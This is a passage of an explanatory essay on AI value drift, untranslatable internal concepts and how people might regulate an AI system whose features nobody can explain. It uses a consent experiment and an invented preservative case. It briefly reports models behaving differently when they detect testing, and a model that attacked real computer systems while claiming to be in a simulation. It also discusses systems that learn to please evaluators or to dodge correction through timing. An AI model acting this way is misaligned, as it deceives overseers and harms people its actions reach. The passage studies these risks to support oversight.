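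*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on continued training to keep a system's error rate below a set limit during deployment. The paper acknowledges that this fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors could do great harm before training corrects them. Westover, Khandelwal and a colleague add, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that developers who rely too heavily on a fixed set of alignment measures to select models may end up with models that drift in ways the measures miss. They give no experimental evidence, but this is a familiar result of optimising a proxy. The hospital has to choose between a frozen system, which may encounter patients unlike those in its tests, and an updated one, which it must test again after every update.

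### An experiment that would isolate concept change

None of these experiments isolates a change in concepts as the cause of a change in values. Nadaf came closest by controlling a representation during training and observing the effect on the model's conduct. But that representation concerned who was speaking, and he didn't test whether the model had begun to classify cases differently.

A decisive experiment would change a model's concept of consent without training it on any choice that involves consent. It could start with a model that reliably refuses to share patients' records without their consent.

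1. Researchers record the model's internal representation of consent, its classification of several hundred patients, and its decisions about the same patients' records. They ask for classifications and decisions in separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence the other.
2. They fine-tune one copy on descriptive clinical notes that count drowsy patients who ticked the box as having "consented". The notes contain no advice, no praise or blame, and no decisions about sharing records. A comparison copy trains on the same notes with "signed" in place of "consented".
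3. They train another copy on the original notes while penalising changes to its representation of consent. For one more copy, they penalise changes to an unrelated representation that carries as much of the model's activity.
4. They repeat all the measurements. They also ask about patients whose cases state plainly whether they understood and agreed, without using the word "consent".

If changing the concept causes the drift, the copy that learned the new grouping should start sharing the records of drowsy patients and still protect everyone else it counts as not consenting. The copy trained on "signed" and the copy whose representation of consent stayed fixed should behave as before. The copy with the unrelated representation fixed should drift. If all four copies share more records, something else in the notes is responsible. If the classifications change but the decisions don't, the decisions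 don't depend on how the model applies the word "consent".

The plainly described cases test whether the model now gives less weight to understanding and agreement. If it still protects a patient who clearly didn't understand, but releases the record when the notes record only that the patient was drowsy and ticked the box, it probably gives them the same weight as before but groups cases differently.

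Researchers should also insert the altered representation into the original model, as Nadaf did with his persona pattern, and see whether both its classifications and its decisions change. They need to check that the copy with the fixed representation has learned the other facts in the notes. Otherwise, the penalty might have prevented the drift by preventing learning altogether. They should repeat the experiment with several models and random seeds because emergent misalignment appears unevenly.

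A positive result would show that a change of concept can cause value drift, but not that it often does. To find out how common it is, researchers could take the same measurements at intervals during ordinary training, as Bhatia and colleagues did when measuring stances, and see whether changes in how a model classifies cases tend to come before changes in what it chooses.

The experiment works only for concepts that people can describe. Researchers could hold an unexplained pattern fixed or insert it into another copy. But they couldn't write notes that change only one unexplained grouping, or choose plainly described cases to compare it with.

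## What changes when nobody can explain the machine's concepts?

An experiment on a concept like consent needs cases that people can describe. In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues asked what researchers could do without such cases, if a language model relied on a distinction that matches no human concept. They distinguished this from other reasons people call a machine alien. A system may be far more capable than people, have goals they would reject, or propose research that nobody would have thought of. People could still understand any of these once someone described them, but an untranslatable concept would stay obscure even to someone who could observe everything inside the model.

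### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues begin with a counting argument. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of internal states that a network could be in at some point in its computation. A property picks out some of these states, so every property is a subset of $\mathcal{Z}$. A description is a finite string of symbols. One could write all such strings in a single list, shortest first, so there are no more descriptions than whole numbers. But Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite and $\mathcal{D}$ contains the properties that some description picks out, then

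$$|\mathcal{D}|\le|\mathbb{N}|\le|\mathcal{Z}|<|\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$ is the set of all properties. Some properties therefore have no description at all.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and one could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. The problem is then the length of the description. Ten units that are each on or off have 1,024 states and $2^{1024}$ properties. Fewer than one in a thousand of these properties has a description shorter than 1,014 bits, because there are fewer than $2^{1014}$ binary strings that short. Most properties therefore have no description much shorter than the full list.

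The argument is valid, but it shows how many properties a network could have, not how many a trained network uses. An idealised thermometer also has infinitely many possible readings, and so more properties than anyone could describe, but a thermostat attached to it may use only one, such as whether the reading is below 20 degrees. Pierucci and colleagues accept this limit, saying that most properties are arbitrary and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that people can't understand.

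The argument from Cantor's theorem also doesn't apply to the concepts that Pierucci and colleagues hope to find. It concerns properties that have no finite description, and nobody could ever locate those. Anything researchers can locate has a finite description, namely the procedure for locating it. The concepts they hope to find would therefore have descriptions, even though they would lack explanations. For example, "states in which this pattern's activity exceeds 3" is a finite description even if nobody knows what the pattern stands for.

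### What searches for concepts tend to find

If trained models did use untranslatable concepts, most current methods would probably miss them. One common method is to train a classifier, or *probe*, to detect a property from a network's activity, which requires examples that people have already labelled. Other methods start from a trait that someone can put into words, such as flattery, and look for the activity that accompanies it. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that their design assumes that only a few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction. Researchers also usually judge the features they find by whether people can name them.

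Pierucci and colleagues compare this situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of aliens in such a vast universe. Researchers may keep finding familiar concepts such as refusal and sentiment because their tools detect little else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise says that work on concepts without a natural human description "remains underexplored".

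This is a good reason not to treat the familiar findings as a complete count of a model's concepts, but it isn't a reason to think that the missing concepts exist. Pierucci and colleagues expect the concepts of models trained mainly on human text to overlap heavily with human ones. The chess study came closer to an open search, since it started from AlphaZero's own choices between moves. But it kept only the candidates that could be taught to another network, so it provides little evidence about concepts that can't be taught this way.

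Systems trained to cooperate with each other might be more likely to form untranslatable concepts, because such training rewards distinctions that are useful to the other agent, whether or not a person could follow them. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Kottur and colleagues in which agents solved a shared task almost perfectly using signals that people found hard to interpret. In experiments by Ohmer and colleagues, the signals that agents developed changed how the agents represented what they saw, and partners' representations became more alike. However, a code that is hard to read may still express ordinary concepts.

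### Locating a pattern without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues use *located* for a representation that researchers can find reliably and change with stable effects. Researchers have *interpreted* it when they can say in human terms what it distinguishes. A biologist can likewise identify a gene, switch it off and record what happens to the animal long before knowing what the gene does.

To test a candidate pattern, researchers would raise its activity from $a$ to $a+\delta$ and measure how much more or less likely some result $Y$ becomes:

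$$\text{effect}=P(Y\mid \text{do } a+\delta)-P(Y\mid \text{do } a).$$

Here "do" means that the researchers set the activity themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. The result doesn't have to mean anything to them. It could be that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a", as long as the researchers measure this the same way each time.

A large enough disturbance anywhere in a network will change its output, so the researchers would also have to try random patterns of the same size and check that the model still writes fluently. Setting a pattern's activity to zero doesn't necessarily remove the distinction it represents, just as a thermometer that reads zero is still measuring temperature, so researchers need to justify whatever state they put in its place. They would also have to confirm each effect on new data, because testing a thousand useless patterns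 against a thousand outcomes would produce about 50,000 effects that pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

These tests matter because a feature can match a recognisable property of the input yet have limited influence on what the network computes. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features from sparse autoencoders behaved this way.

Passing the tests would show that the model uses a pattern. Showing that the pattern is untranslatable is much harder, because attempts to explain it can fail for other reasons. People may have given up too early, or the pattern may mix several ordinary concepts. For example, a pattern that responded partly to French and partly to requests for medical advice would be hard to explain until someone separated the two.

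*Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) argues, more radically, that attempts to make AI systems interpretable mistake abstractions and statistical artefacts for concrete things. On this view, an unexplained pattern might have no explanation because the analysis produced it. The best reply is to intervene on the pattern and observe the effects, since an artefact should not have specific, repeatable effects that random patterns lack. But such effects would show only that the pattern is a real cause, not that it is a concept.

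People also use concepts they can't put into words. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues that some uncertainty about what we refer to remains in both human minds and artificial networks, and that we can understand a language without being able to explain why we understand it. So a concept can be translatable even if nobody has defined it. The chess grandmaster who got better at solving AlphaZero's puzzles may have learned such a concept.

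Pierucci and colleagues report no experiments, and they say their examples are hypothetical. One imagined pattern responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person would say that each overturns an expectation, but the model might be tracking something more exact. Another pattern, which they call an "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share some feature of their spelling. They note that people could describe the echoid completely, so by their own definition it would be strange but not untranslatable.

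The actual evidence from Pierucci and colleagues concerns human categories that fit models badly. Models can recognise that someone is testing them, say so, and behave differently as a result. These abilities vary partly independently, so the term "evaluation awareness" may cover several things inside a model. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems while writing that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. As Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that Claude had an untranslatable concept. Someone may yet explain both cases in ordinary terms.

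### A rule about 100 compounds

In an invented example, a food company uses an AI system to choose preservatives. A rule permits 100 compounds that regulators call "safe" because each passed a 90-day study. The system then forms a new concept that marks 10 of the 100, and nobody can explain it. Researchers find that strengthening the mark on a compound makes the system choose that compound more often.

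Suppose first that they can explain the mark. It picks out compounds that break down exceptionally slowly, which the system favors because they keep food fresh for longer. A toxicologist points out that such compounds might also build up in the body. Regulators order a two-year study, find liver damage that no 90-day study could have revealed, and amend the rule to exclude any compound that the body takes too long to clear. The system's concept was about preserving food, not harm, but it helped because people could connect it to something they cared about.

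Suppose every attempt at explanation fails. Nobody can find a structure, source or measured property that the 10 compounds share, and people know only that the mark changes the system's choices. They can block the compounds, ignore the mark or test what the compounds do.

To choose between blocking and ignoring, regulators could compare the benefit $b$ of using the 10 compounds with the loss $L$ if they turn out to be harmful. If $p$ is the probability of harm, blocking is better when

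$$pL>b.$$

If the loss would be 20 times the benefit, they should block the compounds once $p$ exceeds 5%. But they have little basis for choosing a value of $p$. In the explained case, the link between slow breakdown and accumulation gives them a reason to raise $p$. Without an explanation, they could only estimate it from how often unexplained marks had signalled harm in the past, and they may have no record of that. Ignoring the mark is also riskier than it seems from the marked compounds' 10% share of the list, because the system prefers them and they could make up most of what people eat.

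Testing avoids guessing $p$, but it requires large, long studies when nobody knows what to look for. If a compound caused an otherwise unknown disease in one person in 1,000, a study would need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing a single case. If the compound instead raised the rate of a common disease from 1% to 1.1%, a study would need roughly 160,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Either study would also have to last at least as long as the unknown delay. Researchers who suspected slow clearance could start by measuring how long the compounds stay in the blood of a few volunteers.

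Medicine sometimes proceeds without explanations. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. But doctors knew which disease they wanted to treat, and animal studies and clinical trials showed them what the drug did, whereas the regulators have a mark and don't know which outcome it relates to.

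### How the two cases differ

| | The mark has an explanation | The mark has none |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule can mention | Slow clearance from the body, in any compound | The 10 compounds by name, or the internal pattern |
| How people notice drift | The mark stops matching a separate test | The pattern's effects change, or outcomes get worse |
| Who settles edge cases | Regulators, by deciding how much risk to accept | In effect the system, unless regulators block or test the compound |
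| What counts as success | Correct predictions about the mark, and less harm | A record of good outcomes |

Unlike a list of 10 names, a rule about slow clearance applies to a new compound as soon as someone invents it. If nobody could explain the pattern, regulators could still cover new compounds with a rule that refers to the pattern itself, such as "no compound for which pattern 17 exceeds 3". Like Dingeto's classifiers, such a rule could stop working after further training. Training the system to obey the rule could also fail, because the system could satisfy it by carrying the same information in another pattern and choosing the same compounds as before.

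Suppose the system marked 10 compounds before an update and marks 14 after it. If people know that the mark means slow breakdown, they can measure how quickly the four additions break down. If they break down slowly, the system has learned something, and if they don't, its concept has drifted. Without an explanation of the mark, people can see that the system marks more compounds but can't tell whether this is an improvement or a fault. If the system still marked the same 10 compounds but for a different reason, people would miss the change, which would show only when the system assessed a new compound.

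New compounds also produce edge cases. If pattern 17 reads 2.9 for one of them, just under the limit of 3, regulators have the formal authority to permit it but no grounds for deciding whether to. Whoever chose the limit had no grounds either. If they had an explanation of the pattern, the regulators could ask how long the compound stays in the body and decide how long is acceptable, and any disagreement would be about risk.

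Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to a prophecy from an oracle. Nothing in the prediction's content supports it, so people can believe it only for external reasons, such as the oracle's record. If an AI system has a record of 300 choices and none has caused harm, one can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful choices is below about 1%, provided that future cases resemble past ones and any harm would have shown by now. Both conditions are doubtful for new compounds with delayed effects, which are the cases where an explanation helps most.

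Many real cases would fall between the two. Slow breakdown might explain eight of the marked compounds but not the other two. Regulators could then amend the rule for the eight, but would still have to decide about the rest. An explanation can also be wrong. Regulators who have no explanation know that something is missing, but those who trust a mistaken one may stop looking.

### What a specification can do without explanations

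Pierucci and colleagues suggest that containment and control may sometimes have to come before understanding. The food company can use its means of control without anyone interpreting the mark, but each has a drawback and relies on other concepts.

Regulators could write the rule in terms of observable outcomes, for example that no preservative may raise the rate of liver disease among the people who eat it. Such a rule applies however the system groups compounds. But people must wait for the outcome, and some may be harmed in the meantime. The rule also covers only outcomes that someone has thought to measure. Because "liver disease" is a human concept, a rule based on it will miss kinds of damage that medicine doesn't yet recognise.

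Developers can't avoid this limit by training the system to care about the hidden outcome directly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume that a training objective can't depend directly on anything the developers don't observe. They prove that if training doesn't favor any system over others that perform equally well, then even correct verdicts throughout training may produce something like ARC's human simulator, which predicts the evaluator's verdict. Similarly, a system trained on 90-day studies could learn to find either harmless compounds or compounds that merely pass 90-day studies.

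The theorem shows that this can happen but not how often, and it covers only training that relies on behaviour. It also assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues leave mismatched concepts to future work, so their result doesn't cover cases where the system uses a variable that people have no way to ask about.

The company could tell its system to be cautious in unfamiliar cases and use only compounds that resemble those with a long record of safe use. It would give up some good compounds, and holding back is not always safe, since food without an effective preservative can poison people. A more basic problem is that the rule needs a way to measure resemblance. The 10 marked compounds look ordinary by every measurement chemists have made and stand out only in the system's own representation. A rule that uses the chemists' measure will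 therefore miss them, while one that uses the system's measure relies on a concept nobody understands.

That reliance may be acceptable if the mark serves only as an alarm. The company could require a longer study whenever a compound activates the pattern, and let people decide based on the results. Nobody would have to know what the mark means, and a false alarm would lead to a longer study rather than a permanent ban. But if an update moved the pattern, the alarm could stop working without anyone noticing.

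A stricter approach is to build systems that use only concepts people can understand. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) discusses how to describe a robot's opaque model of its task in a person's vocabulary. The person lists the facts that seem relevant, each of which is either true or false in any given state. The robot needs a way to show the person its states so that they can agree on which states each fact is true in. The company could go further and allow its system to use only such facts when choosing compounds.

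This would remove the mark and any warning it might have given. If the 10 compounds are harmful and nobody has listed slow clearance as a relevant fact, the restricted system can't avoid them, while an unrestricted one might have learned to. A system given only seven readable facts could also still treat the same 10 compounds differently, through a rule about combinations of facts that no one finds meaningful. Seven yes-or-no facts have 128 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 100 compounds its own. Developers would therefore also have to limit how the system combines the facts, which would probably reduce its performance further.

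The company could instead rely on the system to accept correction and stop using a compound when the responsible people object. This works even if nobody can explain the system's reasons, but the correction comes late. If the damage takes two years to appear and a million new customers eat the preservative each year, two million people will have eaten it before anyone has grounds to object.

Corrections can still teach a system how to value a concept that nobody can explain. Judgments of unmarked compounds don't determine how much weight the system should give the mark, just as ratings that missed the security flaw didn't determine the flaw's weight. But once people have seen the liver damage and rejected several marked compounds, the system can learn to avoid the mark, even though people still don't know what it stands for. Lang and Forré prove more generally that when people correctly understand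 only some cases, their feedback can still determine how to value the rest, provided that those cases are varied enough and that a translation exists from the system's features to everything people care about. People must be able to recognise the harm, even if the mark has no human meaning.

If people misjudge, a system that defers to them will repeat their mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, a system that does as well as possible under that evaluator's feedback in all circumstances will reproduce the mistakes.

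Deference also depends on what the system counts as a correction. The system might obey every instruction to stop and still prefer compounds whose harm appears only after the company's studies have ended. People would say it was avoiding correction, but if its concept of correction covered only explicit instructions, it would have broken no rule it recognised. If its preference depended on a concept that nobody could explain, the company would struggle to tell whether the timing was a coincidence.
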